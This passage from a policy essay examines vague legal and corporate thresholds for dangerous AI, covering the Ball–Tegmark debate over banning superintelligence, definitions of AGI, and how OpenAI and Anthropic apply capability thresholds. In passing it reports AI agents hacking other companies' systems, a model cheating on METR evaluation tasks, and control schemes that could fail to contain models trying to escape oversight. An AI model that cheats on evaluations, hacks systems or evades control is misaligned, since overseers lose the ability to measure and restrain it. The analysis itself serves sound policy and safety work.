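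A theory of vagueness won't remove the problem. Epistemicists think that "serious distress" has a sharp boundary, even though nobody can find it. If they are right, the law may already determine who is guilty, but people still can't tell in advance which borderline acts are crimes. Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that if vague language threatens the rule of law, it does so whichever theory of vagueness is correct.

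Silk also discusses the main advantage of vague laws, which is that they leave hard cases to people who will know more about them. In an example he takes from the philosopher Scott Soames, a town bans vehicles from its park and a judge has to decide whether the ban covers skateboards. If the town wanted to reduce pollution, the judge should allow them, but if it wanted to stop accidents on crowded paths, the judge should not. Similarly, a legislature that writes "serious help" into a law on AI doesn't have to predict every kind of help that future models will give.

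This flexibility gives regulators the discretion that xAI complained about. Anderljung and colleagues worry that regulators with the power to list dangerous capabilities will define them more and more broadly. They suggest that legislatures could limit this by stating what regulators must consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm. That narrows the discretion without requiring an exact number, although they expect estimates of scale and probability to be difficult and contentious.

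### Rules that need no single line

Every rule discussed so far divides models into two groups. Much of the objection to an arbitrary line is that so much changes when a model crosses it, and a legislature can make that change smaller by using graded duties. Anderljung and colleagues propose that the results of a risk assessment should determine how a developer may release a model, from release without restrictions, through release with safeguards, to no release.

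In the cost example, suppose a lighter restriction costs 0.3 and prevents 60% of the expected harm. The scheme with the lowest total cost then applies the lighter restriction to models between about 4.1 and 5.7 and the full restriction above that. The total cost falls only from 6.2 to 6.0, because the models in the middle had little effect on the total. The improvement in fairness is arguably larger. A developer that just crosses the first line now faces a cost of 0.3 instead of 1, and crossing the second adds 0.7. But there are now two lines to argue about instead of one. A fee that rose a little with every point on the scale would have no lines, but developers would then have a reason to dispute every point.

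Another approach is to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. The physicist Max Tegmark's proposal to license AI systems works this way. "Safe enough" is still vague under such a rule, but the rule settles unclear cases by keeping a model unreleased when nobody can show whether it qualifies. It also makes the company that knows the model best responsible for testing it, which helps when the uncertainty comes from missing evidence that the developer can gather. When the uncertainty comes from the vagueness of "safe enough", more tests can't resolve it, and the developer can't release the model. If the standard of proof is very demanding, the rule may restrict many harmless models, so its drawbacks have to be weighed like those of any other limit.

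If liability is decided after harm occurs, no one has to classify models in advance. A court can ask whether a particular model injured someone and whether the developer should pay, without deciding how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. The National Law Review describes a California rule, in force since January 2026, that applies to simple and advanced systems alike and prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Liability also has vague boundaries, since courts often have to decide whether someone took "reasonable" care, but they can judge that from the facts of an actual accident.

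This approach comes too late for the worst harms. No company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed millions of people, and a bad enough disaster might leave no court to order compensation. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want to regulate development only for models that could cause harm too serious to remedy adequately afterwards.

People can sometimes ask a court to prevent harm before it happens, but lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about whether such a case over AI could succeed. Still, Nagle (2026) reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, citing the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. A court that ordered such a freeze would have to say which development it covered, so it would still have to decide where to draw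 the line.

A fourth possibility is to let the line move with the evidence. In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues describe a rule that would apply only to models more capable than any already shown to lack seriously dangerous abilities. If a model has passed thorough tests, they reason, we shouldn't expect a weaker one to be dangerous. Each more capable model that passes would raise the line, so the rule would cover less over time. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, because the line is set at the point beyond which nobody has yet shown that models are safe.

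Anderljung and colleagues mention this rule as one option among several and don't recommend it outright. They worry mainly that "more capable" is hard to judge before a developer has trained the new model. The new model might use less computation and less data than a model known to be safe, but have a better algorithm that gives it abilities the older model lacked. A regulator would have to work out which differences matter, using technical information that companies may want to keep secret.

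A regulator applying the rule could also repeat the continuum fallacy. Suppose it counts a new model as known to be safe whenever the model is not detectably more capable than the last one on the list. In the series of 1,000 versions, the regulator would end up approving version 1,000. To avoid this, it has to test each model directly for dangerous abilities before using that model to raise the line, and decide in advance how high a user's chance of success can be before a model fails.

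## The objection that superintelligence and AGI cannot be defined

A regulator can set a limit in advance only if it can describe what it wants to limit. Many people think this is impossible for superintelligence, or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. If they conclude from this that very powerful AI is no different from ordinary software, or that nobody could justify a limit on it, they are committing the continuum fallacy. But people also complain about definitions for better reasons. A complaint doesn't depend on vagueness if it would still apply after everyone agreed on a sharp definition.

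The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, and by July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. The call for a prohibition doesn't define superintelligence. An introductory paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which leaves many borderline cases, such as an AI that outperforms everyone at everything except comedy.

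### What Dean Ball objects to

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the Statement soon after it appeared. In November 2025 he debated it with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* includes a transcript. Ball began by calling superintelligence, and the idea of banning it, "nebulous". That alone would be only half of Walton's argument from vagueness, since it doesn't show that the term is too vague for its purpose. But Ball went on to give three reasons for thinking that a ban would go wrong:

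- A law would have to define superintelligence, and the definition would end up banning systems that people want.
- In practice, lawmakers would ban whichever model was two generations ahead.
- Only an officially approved group could do the research needed to lift the ban, which would give that group a monopoly.

To support the claim about definitions, Ball imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, compressed a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years, and was better than any person at coding and legal reasoning. He expects something like it by about 2030, and thinks it could exist without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. His argument requires that a legal definition would cover this system, but he said only that many plausible definitions would, so lawmakers might find one that didn't. Even the Statement's loose description might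 not cover it. Jeffrey Ladish, a signatory quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes the description to include persuasion, hacking and politics, and Ball didn't say how his system would perform at those.

Ball's example also assumes that the system is safe. But the system would speed up AI research, and Tegmark especially fears AI that improves itself with no human in the loop. If Ball and Tegmark disagree about whether such a system is dangerous, a sharper definition won't settle whether to ban it. If it is harmless, banning it would be a loss, but supporters of the ban could still accept that loss, as they could for the harmless models above the best line in the earlier example. Ball would have to show that the loss is greater than the harm the ban would prevent.

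Ball's prediction about model generations comes closest to the argument of the beard. OpenAI's latest model was then GPT-5, so the ban he described would allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 for being "too scary". A critic committing the fallacy would add that GPT-7 will hardly differ from GPT-6. Ball instead predicted that lawmakers who can't define the danger will choose a crude substitute for it, and we could answer him by giving lawmakers a better substitute.

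Ball's argument about monopoly does not depend on vagueness. Under the Statement, the ban ends once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it. Ball thinks scientists can't find out whether it is safe without building at least large parts of it, so someone would need permission to build them, and the result might be a global cartel of governments. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", since governments already control armies and police.

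An exchange that Zvi reproduces suggests that this argument matters most to Ball. Ball said that his concern was the condition about proving safety, and that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". A permanent ban would need a definition just as much as a temporary one. Zvi suspects that Ball would have objected anyway.

The monopoly argument is weakest where it claims that scientists have to build superintelligence to learn whether they could control it, because they can learn something in other ways. Tegmark and three graduate students studied a popular plan for control, in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones in stages, and calculated that it would fail 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. But such a calculation depends on its assumptions, and calculations alone seem unlikely to produce a broad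 scientific consensus. Ball may be right that the ban would last until somebody built a system, or part of one, under special supervision. A sharp definition of superintelligence wouldn't settle whether that would be worse than several companies racing to build one, because the answer depends on governments and companies.

Ball also thinks the word refers to something. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within twenty years. In the debate, he said he had changed his mind about regulation. He had opposed SB 1047, a California bill about models that might help cause more than $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or biological weapons, because it wasn't obvious to him in early 2024 that the next models could do that. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems before answering and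 did much better at biology and hacking. The following year he supported a narrower bill, SB 53.

He then told Tegmark that he would be willing to adopt a test based on the fear of extinction if someone could devise one with an acceptable threshold. He expected that AI companies would run it even without a law. This offer implies that he didn't think every line was unjustified.

### Banning harms instead of superintelligence

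Tegmark replied that a law needn't mention superintelligence. Under the licensing scheme described earlier, lawmakers would list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and developers would have to convince independent experts that these harms were unlikely enough. He compared this to the regulation of medicines. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused babies to be born without arms or legs. A rule against drugs that damage limbs would miss a drug that damages kidneys, so it is better to require trials that look for any serious side effect.

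Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, not over 100,000 American babies as Tegmark claims. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. The true story supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because Kelsey didn't have to predict the birth defects to prevent most of them in the United States.

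Tegmark's approach moves the vagueness to the boundaries between classes of risk. He would apply safety standards to any system that plausible experts think might cause harm. Because that could include a great deal of software, he would sort systems into classes, with stricter requirements for riskier ones, and someone would have to decide where each class ends. He also expects that nobody could yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, so his licensing requirement would act as a ban on the most powerful systems. Ball complained at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the prohibition in the Statement. The complaint is fair, although the two policies could have much the same effect in practice.

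Ball's first answer to the licensing proposal was that "you can't prove a negative". Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, not for proof that the plane will never crash. This is a good objection to a demand for certainty, but Tegmark was asking for a probability. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose designers have to show by calculation that they expect less than one meltdown in 10,000 years.

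Ball's better point is that it isn't clear what claims to ask for when a system can do almost anything. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to escape human control during a task. If the model behaves well in n independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance is below about 3/n, so the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Running that many is probably feasible, but the result applies only to situations like the tests, and nobody can safely test a model in a situation where it really could overthrow a government. AI developers also have no data on takeovers comparable to the decades of data reactor designers have on how pumps and valves fail. A developer might therefore be unable to show that a model is safe even if it is.

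Ball also worries that a regulator wouldn't limit itself to preventing catastrophes. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, and said he wouldn't support it but wouldn't be particularly concerned by it either. He would worry much more about a panel of interest groups that could reject a model for threatening jobs, or for being dangerous in some looser sense, because established businesses and workers could use it to block useful technology. "Likely to take over the world" is not a precise legal test, so his objection here is to the number of grounds on which a regulator could reject a model, which is a separate issue from how precisely each one is defined.

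The two men also disagree about the danger. When the host, Liron Shapira, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, Ball said about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made up the number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if there is nothing like the FDA for AI. By the rule in the earlier example, Tegmark's figure would justify a fully effective restriction if the catastrophe were at least about 1.1 times as bad as the restriction. With Ball's figure, the catastrophe would have to be at least 10,000 times as bad.

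Even a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, so Ball can't rely on his low estimate alone. He also needs his claims that a ban would create its own dangers and hold back valuable technology. Shapira thinks the two would support similar policies if they agreed on the probability of doom. That seems too strong, because Ball would still fear a monopoly, but they would have much less to argue about.

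### Campaigning for a ban before defining it

Tegmark called the Statement's vagueness "a feature". Zvi reports that Tegmark had already pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". In the debate, Tegmark made the same point about laws against child pornography, saying that broad agreement came first and created the political will for experts to work out details such as whether a child is someone under 16 or under 18. The writer Scott Alexander defended the Statement similarly, arguing that people can establish that they care about something and then come up with specific plans.

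Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The cases also differ because campaigners against child labour could point to six-year-olds working in mills and leave the exact age limit for later, whereas nobody can point to a superintelligence.

The Statement's signatories may also agree with each other less than their number suggests. Tegmark said that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was mainly concerned about losing control of AI. Other signatories feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. A legal definition aimed at loss of control might permit an obedient system that put everyone out of work. People can reasonably call for a ban before settling exactly what it should cover, but they may find that they disagree once somebody drafts the law.

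### Drawing the line at precursors

Katalina, a lawyer who writes on the forum LessWrong, wants an AGI ban that works but thinks campaigners are defining it badly. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), she criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that a rule defined by an outcome can't apply until the outcome has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

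That argument works against a ban on AI that causes extinction, but not against a ban on AI that "could lead to" it, because "could lead to" describes a risk, and laws can penalise people for creating risks. Her own examples show this. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if there has been no deliberate breach, and American law prohibits supplying restricted software abroad without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. The main problem with "could lead to extinction" is that experts disagree about which systems it describes. A developer wouldn't know whether it was breaking the law, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it was.

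Katalina proposes banning precursors, meaning measurable abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. Her illustrative examples are replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically. Her model is nuclear arms control, with its figures of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg for 300 km. She describes these figures as treaty bans, which isn't quite right. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium amounts to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement.

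But the comparison is still useful. 8 kg of plutonium is not different in kind from 7.9 kg, but 8 kg still works as a threshold because inspectors can weigh plutonium and the amount has some connection to what it takes to make a bomb. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure systematic deception, so most of the work of defining these precursors remains.

She rejects the reply that courts routinely use fuzzy terms. Society survives if a court mistakes a murder for manslaughter, but she thinks it would be too dangerous to rely on a ban on AGI if companies could avoid 80% of it. She expects them to treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, following its wording while defeating its purpose.

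The tax example arguably supports the opposite conclusion, because companies can stay just inside a line only if they know where it is. One reader who had worked alongside Japan's national tax authority replied that the authority leaves some lines ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. This gives companies a reason to stay well within the law. The authority also publishes answers to companies' questions, and takes those answers seriously although they don't bind it. Katalina doubted that this would work in Europe, and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to less strict countries. The approach would also give officials the kind of discretion that xAI complained about in Colorado.

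When one reader brought up the former American ban on "assault weapons", Katalina said that its list of particular models and features made it usable as law. Another reader replied that many of the features had more to do with a gun's appearance than its power, and that powerful hunting rifles remained legal. Endicott saw the same danger in precise rules.

Someone else suggested reversing the definition, so that a ban would cover every AI system except those verified to be incapable of the feared abilities. A sceptic objected that this was like calling everything, even a glass of tap water, a nuclear weapon until we had verified that it contained no nuclear material. The reply was that we can clear most things in groups. For example, nothing that weighs less than a kilogram is a nuclear weapon, and neither is anything built to a design from 1925. Regulators could clear spam filters and chess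 programs in the same way, without inspecting each one, but would still have to examine the borderline systems.

### Is AGI a milestone?

Katalina's proposal assumes that some abilities are worth treating as thresholds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, deny that reaching AGI would be an important event at all. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

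1. AI transforms the economy only as people adopt it, which takes decades.
2. A system's capability doesn't determine its power, because people decide what the system is allowed to do.
3. Therefore, no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy or make human control impossible.

This argument doesn't depend on AGI lacking an agreed definition. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sceptics who dwell on the lack of a definition are missing the point. They support the premise about adoption with the history of electricity, computing and the internet, which all took decades to spread. They use medical research to explain the difference between capability and power. If we don't let AI systems run large experiments on people, no AI can do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is.

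In "AGI is not a milestone", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to definitions of AGI on grounds other than blurry boundaries. OpenAI's 2018 definition refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They think such a system would obviously matter, but nobody could tell in a laboratory whether a new model met the definition, because the answer depends on how people use it. An exam score is easy to check but is poor evidence of the model's effects. This objection is strong against using AGI to predict economic change but weaker against a safety rule, which may only need a test that helps regulators decide where to look more closely.

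Neither Ball nor Narayanan and Kapoor commit the continuum fallacy, though some of Narayanan and Kapoor's wording comes close to it. They say that AGI is unobservable because "there is no clear capability threshold that has particular significance", and refer to a presumed tipping point "that we arbitrarily designate as AGI". A reader might take this to mean that weak and powerful systems don't differ because the line between them is arbitrary. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that, and they expect capabilities to keep increasing.

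They do conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should have no implications for safety or policy. That may be right, unless a contract gives the term legal effect, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft did. But it doesn't rule out safeguards triggered by specific abilities. Slow adoption across the economy is weak evidence about the danger from one group that uses a model to design a pathogen.

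Recent events also give some reason to doubt their premise about power. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Capability is still different from power, and the developers still chose how to run those agents. But people can give a system more power than they meant to, and a more capable system may need less of an opportunity to gain power.

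Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI that repeatedly improves AI. They doubt that this feedback would lead to unlimited acceleration, since AI research also depends on things like money, computation and real-world data. But they admit that they could be wrong, and that the result might include sudden changes in AI's effects, so they want early warning systems. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. Even on their view, then, someone has to decide how much ability to improve AI should trigger a warning.

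### Replacing the word

Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, also wants people to stop talking about AGI. In a 2026 essay, she calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Definitions differ on whether AI must match or exceed humans and whether physical tasks count, and some focus on how efficiently a system learns. She thinks this ambiguity did little harm when AI was far from meeting any of the definitions. Now AI meets some definitions and falls well short of others, partly because it is very good at some tasks and poor at others. By February 2026, serious people had claimed on at least three occasions that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was a decade or more away.

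The difficulty of defining "superintelligence" and "AGI" is more a problem of ambiguity than of vagueness. Two people who disagree about whether a model is AGI may be talking about different things, whereas two people who disagree about whether a man is tall are both talking about his height, even though "tall" is vague. People can remove the ambiguity by saying what they mean, even if their definitions still have borderline cases.

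Toner suggests using more specific milestones when predicting a major change:

- fully automated AI research, which might lead to very rapid progress
- AI as adaptable as people, which might cause permanent mass unemployment
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

These terms are vague too. Research that needs a person for one hour a month may or may not count as fully automated. But there is a reason to care about each milestone, and that reason helps people decide how to treat borderline cases. If the worry is very rapid progress, one hour of human help a month hardly matters.

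Tegmark prefers to make the term AGI precise. He told Ball about a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that scores models against a definition of AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The definition gives people a shared meaning, but a total score can hide differences that matter for safety. Two models could both score 57% when one lacks long-term memory and the other can't write code, and the second would be much less capable of hacking.

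Toner still finds the term "superintelligence" useful because superintelligence is far enough from current AI for the word to point people in roughly the right direction. Ball thinks we are already too close to it for such a loose term to be useful. He borrowed an analogy from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a driver going to Chicago needs only the city's name at the start but needs a street and house number near the end. Campaigners may be able to use Toner's loose sense of the word for now, but anyone drafting a law will need a more precise definition.

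### "Super intelligence" by executive order

The American government has since made the word harder to use in Toner's way. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying that "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that the order binds only the executive branch and can't change the legal definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 Act of Congress. But in the government's own documents, the term now covers ordinary AI, including spam filters, which most people wouldn't call superintelligent without a long sorites argument to persuade them.

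On the same day, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page commitment to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Despite its title, the accord concerns companies that develop "frontier models". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its contents layer by layer but mentions no definition of super intelligence, and neither do the reports by IANS and Hindustan Times. The signatories can manage without one because the accord carries no legal penalties. "Frontier" is also vague, but a company that has volunteered to audit its models has little reason to dispute in court whether they count as frontier models.

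Lawmakers who wanted to ban superintelligence would have to define it more carefully. The executive order gives the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and advise whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress renamed everything the law now calls AI "super intelligence", a ban on it would cover spam filters, and lawmakers would need another word for what the Statement's signatories want to prohibit.

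## Borderline cases under company capability thresholds

AI companies regularly have to decide whether a new model has reached a capability level described in their own safety policies, whereas nobody has yet had to decide whether a particular model is superintelligent. Some of these new models are borderline cases. The company still has to decide, because it must either release the model with some set of safeguards or hold it back.

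### From a written level to a safeguard

Under a capability threshold, a company writes down a level of ability that would call for extra safeguards, tests each new model for signs of that ability, judges from the results whether the model has reached the level, and adds the safeguards if it has. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its announcement of a major rewrite of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

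These levels describe abilities, but people care about harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits on risk itself, like the American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They think such limits are better in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to depend on. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose which abilities should trigger safeguards, and then rely mainly on those ability limits. A test score is only evidence of an ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

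The wording of capability thresholds is one source of vagueness. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". "Significantly", "basic", "serious" and "catastrophic" all have borderline cases. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, is somewhat more exact. It covers models that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, a small number means something like hundreds, and the weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

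Other companies' thresholds also use vague words, and they don't all describe the same kind of thing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

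Even if a perfect trial found that 9% of biology undergraduates could complete some dangerous step with a model's help, compared with 5% without it, people could still disagree about whether that help was significant.

Real tests also leave gaps in the evidence. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and attributes it to the immature science of evaluation.

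### Three rules for unclear cases

A company can treat a model in the unclear zone in three ways:

- It can add safeguards only when the model has clearly reached the level.
- It can add safeguards unless it can rule out that the model has reached the level.
- It can add safeguards at a lower level, which leaves a margin.

The earlier series of 1,000 versions shows how these rules differ. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance that an unskilled user completes the dangerous task, and version 391 is the first to reach it. The developer tests each version with 100 users. At 95% confidence, 16 or more successes would show that the chance is above 10%, and 4 or fewer would show that it is below. Any result from 5 to 15 would not show whether the chance is above or below 10%.

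| When the developer adds safeguards | Successes needed out of 100 | First version expected to score that high |
|---|---|---|
| When the version has clearly reached 10% | 16 | 418 |
| When it can't rule out 10% | 5 | 353 |
| At a lower level of 4% | 4 | 342 |

If every version scored as expected, the first rule would let through, without safeguards, 27 versions that had reached the level. The second would put safeguards on 38 versions that hadn't reached it, and the margin would put them on 49 such versions. Which mistake is worse depends on the safeguards' drawbacks and how much harm they prevent, as with any other threshold.

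The first rule has a more serious problem if the company leaves "clearly" to its evaluators' judgement instead of fixing a score. Each release is hardly different from the last, so the evaluators can apply the tolerance premise to "hasn't clearly reached the level" and pass every release up to version 1,000. They can do this honestly, because each release looks like a small improvement on a product that people already use without disaster. A company about to launch also has an incentive to find that reassuring.

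A fixed score or a fixed baseline prevents this. Under its current policy, Anthropic has to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed. A slightly better model may not need a new analysis, but it doesn't join the comparison group until its risks have been analysed. Small improvements therefore add up until the difference is significant and a new analysis is required.

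A company can take the second rule too far in the opposite direction. Tests can rarely rule out an ability, and a model slightly weaker than one the company couldn't clear will also be hard to clear. A company that kept reasoning this way would eventually put heavy safeguards on spam filters. To avoid this, it must say in advance what evidence would be enough to clear a model, such as four or fewer successes in the example.

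A margin doesn't remove the unclear zone, because some models will be borderline cases of the lower level. But mistakes about those models do less harm, since they are still some way below the level that matters. Deciding how wide to make the margin is difficult. In the example, a version with a 4% chance is about 50 versions short of 10%, so a 4% trigger suits a developer that tests every 50 versions. That calculation is possible only because the curve is known.

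Anthropic can't precisely predict how its models' dangerous capabilities will grow with compute. Its first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method), and tests were supposed to give a warning that far ahead of the dangerous level. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area weren't explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. The company dropped the number in October 2024 and now makes rougher estimates of how its models will improve.

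### A 48-hour threshold

The three rules can give different answers about a real model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

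How evaluators score cheating affects a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length, completes eight honestly, cheats on four and fails the other eight. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator ignores those four attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of ten percentage points can change the time horizon a lot.

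A company might require extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is below that threshold on METR's lowest reading and above it on the other two. The company would not add the safeguards if it acts only when a model has clearly passed the threshold, but it would add them if it acts unless it can rule out that possibility. If the threshold were ten hours, the company would add them on any of the three readings.

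To settle the disagreement, the company has to decide what the threshold is for, not just define "48 hours" more precisely. If it worries about a model that could do two days of research without help, a solution obtained by cheating shouldn't count, because the model hasn't done the work. If it worries about a model that gets around restrictions, the cheating is part of the danger. It should choose a scoring rule before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that suits its launch date. Even then, the higher readings would be weak evidence. METR had warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

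### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, and the company has generally treated a model as having reached a level when it couldn't rule that out. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

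The phrase "treated as High" is useful because it lets a company state its choice of safeguards without claiming to know whether the model's capability is actually High.

GPT-6 Astra was at first an unclear case of the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold and said it was strengthening its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model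 could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had passed the threshold for these safeguards. It could no longer clearly do so for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't determined that the model had passed the threshold.

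In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it. It added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. This is a weakness of acting whenever danger can't be ruled out. The possibility of danger may be enough reason for a company to put a filter on its own model, but competitors and legislatures will want stronger evidence before they accept or impose expensive requirements.

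Precaution also becomes harder as safeguards become more demanding. Anthropic could introduce ASL-3 by itself at a reasonable cost, but the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company won't commit to following those recommendations on its own. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expected this move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Because less now depends on declaring that a model has reached a level, Anthropic has less reason to avoid doing so, but the declaration also protects the public less.

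In the system cards it published with its models in 2026, Anthropic calls the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the threshold for novel ones CB-2. It concluded that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with the CB-2 finding, because a model can significantly help a skilled team without replacing the rare specialist the team would otherwise need.

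Anthropic had revised the wording of the novel weapons threshold two weeks before that card came out, to "better track the threat model of concern". It published a marked-up copy of the change, so anyone who suspects that the company changed the threshold to keep its new model below it can check whether the new wording is easier to satisfy.

### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic originally relied on judgement to apply its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but has since tried to make the threshold numerical. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude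 Opus 4.5.

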